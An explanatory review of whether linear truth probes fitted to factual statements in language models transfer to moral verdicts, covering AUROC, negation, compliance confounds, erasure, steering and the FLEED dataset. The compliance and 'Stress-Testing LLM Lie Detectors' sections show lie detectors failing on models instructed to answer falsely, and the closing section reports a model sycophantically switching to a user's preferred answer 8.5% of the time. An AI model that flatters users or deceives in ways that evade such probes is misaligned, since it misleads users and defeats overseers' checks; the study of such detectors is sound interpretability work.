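# Do truth probes trained on factual statements work on moral statements in language models?

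## What is tested when a truth probe is applied to moral statements?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Researchers can inspect every number it computes, and several groups have searched those numbers for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. They usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and returns a score for the statement the model has just processed. Researchers mostly train truth probes on statements of plain fact, such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means. This training leaves open how a probe will score a moral statement, such as "It was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog spoiled meat."

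Interest in testing truth probes on moral statements comes from a debate about whether language models have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: it should be accurate and coherent, the model should use it, and it should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding works across subjects. A probe that classifies moral statements as well as it classifies factual statements about cities would suggest that the model holds moral judgments in the way it holds factual beliefs.

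The behavioural evidence that language models have beliefs comes largely from non-moral questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the model's answers to others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 on a ranking measure where guessing would score 0.5. The test cases were kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the outcomes of social science experiments, none of which requires a moral judgement.

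### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32). In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer. Many papers call it the "hidden state" or "residual stream". In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model of the same family, each activation has 8,192 numbers.

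Information in these models moves only from left to right, so in "The earth is round", the activation at "The" contains nothing about roundness, while the activation at the last token can contain information about the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a false sentence placing Chicago in Canada and asked the model to label it as true or false. They then replaced single activations with the matching ones from a run in which the sentence named Toronto. The label moved toward "TRUE" when they replaced the activation at the city name, the end of the sentence, or the position where the answer forms. They concluded that the end of the sentence probably stores its truth value, and read their activations at the full stop. Other teams average activations over all the tokens of a statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) do this at layer 33 of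 Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They chose the layer by comparing how well probes transferred between kinds of truth, so their choice somewhat favours transfer.

A linear probe is a list of weights w, one for each entry of the activation x. Its score is the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , and comparing the score with a cut-off gives a label. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it. A "truth direction" is a w that gives high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones.

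Two common ways to find w are the difference of means and logistic regression. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression converts w·x plus a constant into a probability that the statement is true, and adjusts w and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose an activation has only two entries. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it, and a false one subtracts (1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as sentence length, adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). The difference of means points along (1, 0), which is how true and false statements differ, but its scores also vary with sentence length. Logistic regression moves toward (1, −1), because that combination cancels the effect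 of length. It separates true from false statements better, but its direction no longer matches the difference between them. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression, which is one reason, discussed below, why a direction that classifies statements well may steer a model badly.

### Transfer and AUROC

To measure transfer, a researcher fits w on one set of statements, freezes it, and applies it to another set. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect statement in which the correct statement has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

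Because only the order of the scores counts, adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the result. This helps when the test statements are formatted differently from the training statements, as moral ones usually are. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on raw text to statements inside chat formatting. The formatting shifted the offset of the scores but left the direction intact, so a fixed cut-off might have mislabelled many of the statements even though their ranking was preserved.

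An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Ying and colleagues got this result by asking a model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expected false statements, so a true one counted as the lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Flipping its sign would give 0.72, so the activations carry usable information. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a reversed direction as a different code, because someone who does not know when to flip the sign cannot use it.

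A probe's transfer score also has to be higher than wording alone can produce. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing it with a "transfer floor", the score of a classifier trained on word patterns from the source set, with no access to the model, and tested on the target set. For training on number comparisons and testing on Spanish translations, the floor was 0.49 in accuracy and the published probes scored 0.97, so wording could not have produced the probes' result. Moral test sets need the same check, since a classifier may be able to predict many of the labels from words such as "stole" or "not".

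### A correct verdict and a good act

A moral statement can be labeled by whether its verdict is correct or by its moral valence, which is how good or bad the described act is regardless of the verdict. These labels are easy to confuse. For example, "I helped a stranger; this is wrong" describes a good act but gives an incorrect verdict.

A truth probe should respond to whether the verdict is correct, and crossing the two labels tests whether it does. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reprints an item from ETHICS, a large benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, in which someone feeds a neighbour's dog expired meat. Adding a harmless variant with fresh food and pairing each act with the verdicts "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong" gives four items. Ying and colleagues use these two verdicts for their ethical data. The last three columns of the table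 show how a fact-trained probe would score each item under three assumptions about the model.

| Act | Verdict | Verdict correct? | One shared coordinate | Separate moral coordinate | Correctness mixed with valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired meat | This is wrong | yes | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Expired meat | This is not wrong | no | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Fresh food | This is wrong | no | −1 | 0 | +1 |
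| Fresh food | This is not wrong | yes | +1 | 0 | +3 |

In the first case, we assume the model has a single coordinate for correctness, set to +1 for correct statements and −1 for incorrect ones, whether factual or moral. A probe trained on facts finds that coordinate and gives the four items +1, −1, −1 and +1. Both correct items score higher than both incorrect items, so the AUROC for correctness is 1. When we relabel the same items by the goodness of the act, the harmless act and the bad act each have one score of −1 and one of +1. Of the four possible pairs, the harmless act scores higher in one, the bad act scores higher in another, and two are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, which means a probe that detects only correctness can't distinguish good acts from bad ones.

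If moral correctness has its own coordinate, the fact-trained probe gives that coordinate no weight. All four items then score 0, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC for correctness is 0.5. The model may still separate right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly, along a direction that could not be learned from the factual data.

The last column shows why middling scores need careful interpretation. The fact-trained probe has also picked up some valence, perhaps because the false statements in its training set were also the unpleasant ones, and its score is correctness plus twice the goodness of the act. Its AUROC is 1 for valence and 0.75 for correctness, and the correctness figure alone could be read as decent partial transfer.

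Crossing also makes correctness depend on the act and the verdict together, so neither predicts it alone. Any score that is a weighted sum of the goodness of the act and the presence of "not" has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This is because the two correct items have equal and opposite scores, as do the two incorrect ones, so for every correct item ranked above an incorrect one, another is ranked below. A probe that does better must be using something the model computed by combining act and verdict. If a test set contained only the verdict "This is wrong", every correct item would describe a bad act, and a detector of bad acts would look like a perfect truth probe.

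Much published work on "moral directions" uses labels other than true and false. *Value Entanglement* (2026) treats moral value as valence, the amount of goodness in a statement. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains its probes to separate morally loaded sentences from matched neutral ones, so a high score indicates that a sentence has a moral topic, not that its claim is right or wrong. The two things to keep separate are valence ("what is good") and assent ("what is true"), as Lu, Song and Wang (2025) call them in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. Assent is the model's agreement with a claim. It matches correctness only where the model gets the answer right, which is one reason to test on easy cases.

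The standard for correctness also differs between the two domains. We can check which country Chicago is in with an atlas, but the ETHICS labels rest on the judgment of annotators recruited online in the United States, Canada and Britain. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) reports that when annotators in India relabelled the short everyday scenarios in the test set, their majority votes agreed with the existing labels in 93.9% of cases. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but a moral verdict counts as correct in these experiments when it matches what most annotators thought.

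Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their factual datasets cannot separate true statements from widely believed ones, because they deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial facts. A probe trained on such facts may have learned to detect whether most people accept a statement. That probe would transfer very well to moral verdicts labelled by majority opinion, so success there would not show that it detects truth. Telling the two apart would require statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and it is hard to identify moral examples without taking a side.

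A probe result can show how a model encodes moral claims, but not that they are true. Metaethics addresses whether moral statements express beliefs at all, as cognitivism holds, and whether all such beliefs are mistaken, as error theory holds. Lu (2026) discusses both questions as they apply to AI in *Meta-ethics and AI*. Even if error theory were right, a model trained on the writing of people who talk as if cruelty were really wrong could place "cruelty is wrong" and "Paris is in France" on one coordinate. Lu also denies that present models reason morally, on the ground that they do not derive their own principles, and a shared coordinate would not answer that objection.

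### Four tests of a shared direction

A shared direction encodes the difference between correct and incorrect for both factual and moral statements. Researchers look for one by testing transfer, comparing the geometry of two probes, and using erasure and steering. Each method tests something slightly different, and the results can disagree.

Transfer is the most direct test. If a probe trained on facts ranks moral verdicts correctly on a crossed test set, and does so better than wording alone would allow, then at least one direction works for both. A failure to transfer is less conclusive. Suppose factual correctness appears on two coordinates, one that moral statements share and one that only facts use. Training on facts alone does not favor the shared coordinate, so the probe may use the other one. Ying and colleagues make the general argument that poor transfer may mean the training data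 failed to pick out a common direction that does exist.

Geometric alignment compares two finished probes, one trained on facts and one on morals. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. It can mislead badly, because activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Take a fact probe with weights (1, 3, 0) and a moral probe with weights (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.1, nearly a right angle. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and only 0.01 along the other two, the large weights multiply numbers that barely change, and the probes give almost the same scores. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it:

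cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For the two probes above it comes to about 0.92. The discrepancy occurs in practice as well. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on definitions ("a triangle has three sides") reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the ordinary cosine between the two probes was close to zero. A low ordinary cosine between a factual and a moral probe is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the two domains apart.

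Erasure removes information about a label from a model's activations, usually with least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making the average activation of the two classes equal. After that, no linear probe can predict the label better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a label with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction once the activations are rescaled to vary equally in all directions. To test whether factual and moral correctness share a linear representation, researchers erase factual correctness, apply the same change to the activations of moral statements, and train a new moral probe on the result. If the new probe does no better than chance, the activations held no linear information about moral correctness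 beyond what the erasure removed.

If a new moral probe still succeeds after the shared direction is erased, the model may still have had a direction common to facts and morals. Suppose it encodes moral correctness along two directions, one shared with facts and one separate. The fact-trained probe then transfers perfectly, and a new moral probe also works perfectly after the shared direction is erased, because it can use the separate one. Erasure therefore tests whether the shared direction is the only one that encodes moral correctness, which transfer alone cannot show. Equal average scores for true and false statements do not force AUROC to 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out. If four true statements score −3, 1, 1 and 1 and four false ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but the true statement scores higher in three quarters of the pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

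None of these three tests settles whether the model uses the information the probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that a property can be readable from activations without playing any part in the model's predictions. Erasure can test for this if the researcher runs the rest of the model on the altered activations and checks its answers. Steering also tests for it. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αw, and records how the answers change. According to Lu and colleagues, steering along the value direction should barely change factual answers if value and truth use separate pathways, but should change those answers too if both rely on a common core.

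The best direction for steering a model is often not the best for reading it, for the reason given in the sentence-length example. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and used them to steer LLaMA-2-13B on Spanish translations. An effect of 1 meant that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as real truths. The logistic-regression direction achieved 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, though the two classified the translations about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions between those two. They held the side effect on neutral text fixed, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. In all three models they tried, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means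 than the best direction for reading. If steering along a fact probe doesn't change a moral judgment, the reason may therefore be a poor choice of steering vector.

The split also appears inside a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a factual truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features and tested which ones influenced the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the answer was most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that were only aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

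Their experiment also shows how successful steering can mislead. In one run on 800 statements, removing the 16 features on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had been told to answer deceptively, and the intervention pushed its answers toward "False" without making them more accurate. Something similar could make moral and factual judgments move together even if the model has no shared representation of correctness, since a vector that makes "Yes" more likely everywhere will shift both. Reversing the question, so that agreeing with the statement requires the answer "No", would distinguish a push toward agreement from a push toward a word.

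## How well do truth probes carry over from one kind of factual statement to another?

Truth probes often lose accuracy when the topic, sentence form or prompt changes, even if every statement is factual. A probe that scores badly on moral statements may have failed for this reason or because of something specific to morality. Experiments on factual statements alone show how much accuracy probes lose from these changes.

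### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations for true and false statements about several subjects. The network could then label statements about a subject it had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and added negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Because "not" reverses a statement's truth without changing its topic, the network had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, rather than truth itself.

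Truth probes might be detecting how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on non-factual passages that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some factual datasets, especially those in which true statements tend to be improbable. True negated statements are often improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gives the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the sentence false.

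Marks and Tegmark also found that in LLaMA-2-13B the direction separating true from false city statements could lie almost at right angles to the direction separating their negations. Training on both kinds of sentence together improved transfer, mostly to other negated sentences. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained why in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). In their account, the activation a of a statement is roughly

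a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a polarity direction, which separates true from false in affirmative sentences and does the opposite in negated ones.

Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences will score true negated statements above false ones by an amount proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore transfers when t_G is longer, performs at chance when the two are equal in length, and reverses when t_P is longer, ranking false negated statements above true ones. Training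 on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels t_P and leaves only t_G. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found almost complete reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and good transfer from the middle layers on.

Negation matters for moral test sets because a crossed set contains both "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong". Suppose moral verdicts follow the same formula, t_P has twice the squared length of t_G, and the probe was trained only on affirmative facts. Affirmative verdicts then score +3 when correct and −3 when incorrect, while negated verdicts score −1 when correct and +1 when incorrect. The AUROC over all four is 0.75, which could pass for decent transfer even though the probe ranks the negated verdicts in the wrong order. Reporting AUROC separately for affirmative and negated verdicts would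 expose the problem, and including negated facts in the training set should prevent it.

### From one training set to forty

Negation is only one way a training set can be too narrow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the probe correctly classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

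They then gathered 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and trained on 41 of them. They tested on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task absent from the training data: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means, compared with 65% for asking the model directly whether each answer was right. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the gain came more from the variety of datasets than from the number of examples. Logistic regression reached 79% when the training data also included examples from the test datasets, so it was still about ten points less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

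Two features of the design limit what this result shows about a single truth direction. First, the probe's input was the joined outputs of selected attention heads from many layers, so its weights do not form a direction in any one layer's activation space. Second, the labels covered much more than truth. In the sentence-completion tasks, a "correct" item is a passage with a fitting ending, and on one of these datasets the difference of means reached only 59.5%.

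### The dispute of 2025

Two papers published in 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that when a probe fails on negated sentences, the failure is due more to the model than to the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including animal classes, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that standard, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and succeeded on four or five in the models in between. These counts show whether the probes ranked true statements above false ones more often than the reverse, but they give little information about how well the probes work.

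Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes were not finding a truth direction in noise. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for one topic had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. Probes trained on simple statements carried over to sentences joined by "and" or "or", exam questions, trivia and summaries of news articles. On the exam questions, they generally beat probes trained on other exam questions. Clean, easy training data may therefore be more useful than data that resemble the test, which is encouraging for training probes on facts and testing them on moral statements.

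Azizian and colleagues had three small models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers trained a probe for each dataset on activations at the end of the answers. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but performed much worse across most other pairs of datasets. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, although it exceeded 0.7 for the probes from two of the general-knowledge datasets.

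The title's word "orthogonal" overstates the geometric result. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the main model's activations, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Values well below 0.5 can therefore still reflect real overlap. Differences in cosine also accounted for only about 35% of the variation in transfer loss. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Azizian and colleagues combined the probes from six datasets into a weighted sum, with the weights fitted to the seventh dataset. The sum still did worse than a probe trained from scratch on the seventh dataset, and so did a single probe trained on all six others.

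Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies labelled different things. Bao and colleagues mostly used researcher-supplied statements about facts the model had probably learned, so the false ones conflicted with that knowledge. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers. A model often answers wrongly because it hasn't learned the right answer, and in that case its activations may contain no information that the answer is false. The probe then has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between biology and arithmetic.

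A further experiment by Bao and colleagues supports this reading. They sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, 55% of which were right, and kept the ones that a fact-trained probe classified as true. The probe kept 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so it accepted about 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The fixed cut-off may be partly to blame, since the best cut-off can shift when the format changes, but the result is still far from the near-perfect scores that probes achieve on simple statements.

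Moral experiments are closest to Bao and colleagues' design when researchers write the verdicts and choose easy cases, and the factual baseline for these experiments is high. When an experiment instead labels a model's own moral answers as right or wrong, researchers should expect a larger drop in probe performance from the start. Ying and colleagues offer another explanation for the mixed results, proposing that models have both general and specific truth directions.

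Truth directions from simple facts have also transferred to claims about people's motives, which are closer to moral subject matter. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fitted a truth direction in Qwen3-32B to statements about cities and Spanish words. They then trained copies of the model on documents that described AI users as mainly helpful, exploitative, self-advancing or focused on the task. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored closer to "true" along this direction than the competing claims. The least pleasant claims scored highest in the copy trained on documents about exploitation, so the direction was not simply measuring how pleasant a claim sounded. Training had also made each copy assign a higher probability to the text of the claims in its documents. This is harder to separate from truth, although the pattern held when the researchers negated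 the claims.

### What a probe can pick up besides truth

One thing a probe can pick up is wording, which the transfer floor described earlier measures. *How High Is 0.6?* expresses a probe's score as a share of the room above that floor:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

For transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, the accuracies reported earlier give U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.94.

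When training and testing used the same dataset, the floor was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the two sets of number comparisons. A sentence that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is almost always true, so a classifier can do well without comparing any numbers. A high score from a probe trained and tested on such sentences therefore shows little about the model. Testing on a different dataset removes most of this advantage. When the training data were city statements and their negations and the test data were negated translations, the floor fell to 0.50, while the published probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. The probes could not have scored this well by detecting probable text either, because true statements in the negated translations tend to be less probable than false ones.

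A low floor rules out shortcuts based on wording, but a probe may still have learned some property other than truth that the model computes. The prompt affects which properties are available. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same statements alone and after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple statements about cities, the truth directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, so whether the model was asked to judge a statement mattered more than how it was asked. Probes trained on the statements alone were less accurate when the instruction was added, and in some layers the drop was large.

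Using the instruction for both training and testing, by contrast, improved transfer. A probe trained on two-step sums, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to city statements when both were presented as bare text. With an instruction to judge correctness, its average AUROC on the city statements was 0.96. An experiment that trains a probe on bare factual statements and tests it on questions about right and wrong changes both the prompt and the subject, so either change could explain a poor result.

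Poulis and colleagues found that probes also carry over poorly from easy statements to harder ones. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can check a two-city list by looking up two separate facts, but a longer list requires it to keep count. Moral scenarios that depend on several details may cause a similar drop, which is another reason to begin with simple ones.

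The most troubling confound for moral statements is compliance, meaning whether text does what the model was told to do. Marks and Tegmark excluded compliance from their definition of truth, but a probe could still learn it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which truth and compliance conflict. The model receives a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the incorrect answer, "[11]", follows it.

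They built two more tests with the same design. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make false answers more probable than true ones. In the other, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. They also paired true and false answers with prompts that give the model a persona, such as a committed flat-earther. The table gives AUROCs for factual correctness in Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data for the probe | False answer more probable | Character holds false belief | False answer follows instruction | Answers under a persona |
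|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare factual statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Chat replies, plus correct answers that break instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

All but one of the earlier detectors in the study were reversed on the compliance test, with AUROCs below 0.4. The exception scored 0.96 there but was completely reversed on the test with the false belief.

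Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves, and addressed the confounds mainly by changing the training data. They added yes/no questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually true. They also added a third topic, chemical symbols. A perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising after such training, but the probe also did better on the persona prompts, which were not in its training data. Other confounds may remain, because in Gemma 4 one of the earlier detectors did almost perfectly on all three confound tests but had an AUROC of only 0.17 under the persona prompts.

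A probe that detects compliance instead of correctness could still sort moral verdicts well, which would make transfer to moral statements look better than it is. Developers train chat models to give decent moral advice, so the correct verdict on an easy case is usually also the one the model has learned to give. A test that tells the model to give the wrong verdict, and then scores both verdicts under that instruction, would separate compliance from correctness.

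### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the probes described so far score every statement on one scale from false to true, so they can't mark a statement as one that the model can't settle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this is a mistake. They call a statement "neither" for a model when the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. A two-way probe must still score such a statement, and a score in the middle could mean that the model is undecided or that the probe isn't detecting anything relevant.

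Their alternative consists of three linear classifiers, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". Each is trained on the activations of every token in a sentence, because the signal may not be at the full stop. The first step fits a classifier, assuming only that at least one token in a sentence carries the signal for its label, such as "true". The second step selects the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The third step fits the final classifier to the selected tokens. A regression then turns the three scores into probabilities, and a calibration step called conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains more than one label, the prediction is uncertain.

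Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even with the calibration step added. The three-way probe classified them better and also transferred better between datasets. Its "true" and "false" directions were nearly independent, scoring 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 for a single axis and 2 for two fully independent directions. Steering along the "true" direction also shifted the probability of correct completions more than steering along a difference of means did, with standardised effects of 0.44 and 0.16 respectively.

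Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three datasets, which cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They chose these because anyone can verify whether each claim is true, and they included no moral statements. They mention contested claims as an example of what a two-way probe cannot represent, but they did not test any.

A "neither" option would help with moral statements. Some verdicts are disputed, and a probe that can only classify "Euthanasia is wrong" as true or false may attribute to the model a position it doesn't hold. The option would also make failures easier to interpret. If a fact-trained probe scores at chance on moral verdicts, the model may encode moral correctness along a separate direction, or it may represent moral claims as having no truth value. Unlike a two-way probe, a three-way probe could distinguish these cases by classifying the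 verdicts as "neither" in the second.

The existing "neither" classifier could not simply be applied to moral verdicts, because its training examples contain made-up words and it may partly detect unfamiliar names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates invented statements from fictional ones and measures how much a model's other truth judgments change when either kind is relabeled as true. A disputed moral claim differs from both kinds because it uses ordinary words and the model's training data probably includes many arguments on each side. A three-way test of moral statements would need training examples that include disputed claims, both moral and factual, so that the classifier did not just learn to label moral statements "neither".

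## Do probes trained on facts sort moral judgments correctly, and the reverse?

Ying and colleagues trained truth probes on four kinds of non-moral statement and on moral verdicts, then tested each probe on all five kinds. They report good transfer between the moral verdicts and the other kinds, in both directions. This appears to be the only published experiment that trains a truth probe on facts and tests it on moral claims, or the reverse, so its design matters a great deal. The rule for calling a moral item "true" is an important part of that design, and it is unclear.

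### Five kinds of truth

The FLEED dataset is named after fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. For the four non-moral kinds, Ying and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini-3-Pro write true claims, then make each one false by adding "not", substituting an opposite, changing a number or inserting wrong information. The researchers removed weak and ambiguous items by hand, which left about 600 true and 600 false statements of each kind.

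| Kind | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O. | Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |

The moral items come from the commonsense part of ETHICS. As *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* explains, crowd workers wrote pairs of short first-person scenarios with similar wording, in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not in the other. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) gives the example of painting a room red with Alex's favourite paint or with Alex's blood. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed. Ying and colleagues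 took 4,000 items from this collection, all under 100 characters.

Each item in FLEED is a short chat. For the non-moral kinds, the user writes "Please tell me a fact." and the assistant replies with a true or false claim. For the moral kind, the user describes an act and the assistant replies "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The researchers supplied both sides, so the model processed the replies but did not produce them.

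In the main experiment, on Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the reply, but not the user's message, and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into five parts and, for each part, tests a probe trained on the other four.

A probe trained on one of the non-moral kinds of statement had 8,192 weights but only about 960 training examples. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can almost always separate its training data perfectly along many different directions, most of which would be useless on moral verdicts. The researchers chose the layer partly for good transfer, but nothing in a factual training set pushes the probe towards a direction that also works on moral statements. Good transfer is therefore informative, provided that the moral labels measure what they should.

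### How well the probes transferred

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new items of the kind it was trained on. Ying and colleagues report that a probe trained on any one of the five kinds also transferred effectively to the other four, and that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. They present the full set of scores as a heat map and quote only a few in the text, none of them for transfer between moral verdicts and any other kind.

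| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five kinds | New items of the same kind | above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any non-moral kind | Ethical | "effective", no figure in the text |
| Ethical | Any non-moral kind | "effective", no figure in the text |
| Any of the five kinds | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
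| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds | about 0.28 |

The size of the moral scores matters because "effective" could describe an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.99. A score near 1 on a test set that crosses acts with verdicts would mean that the probe ranks statements almost entirely by correctness, while a lower score could come from a probe that mixes correctness with valence. Ying and colleagues describe the transfer as perfect once in their appendix. Elsewhere, their list of the kinds of statements with high mutual transfer includes only the four that Gemini wrote, perhaps because that comparison left out the moral data. The evidence that the probes transferred to moral verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence of how well they transferred.

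The most similar experiment is in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which compared directions separating acceptable from unacceptable versions of a sentence. In 14 models, the directions from descriptive and moral sentences were similar, with cosines of 0.62 to 0.88. This suggests some common structure, but the labels mark acceptability, not truth, and a cosine does not show how well a probe would classify.

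### Why did probes fail on two kinds of lie?

To collect examples of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They then repeated the questions with an invented biography of an expert user and the answer that this user preferred. The model switched from its own answer to the user's 8.5% of the time, and the researchers counted each switch as a lie. Each lie has a matching control with the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, but it contradicts its original answer only in the lie.

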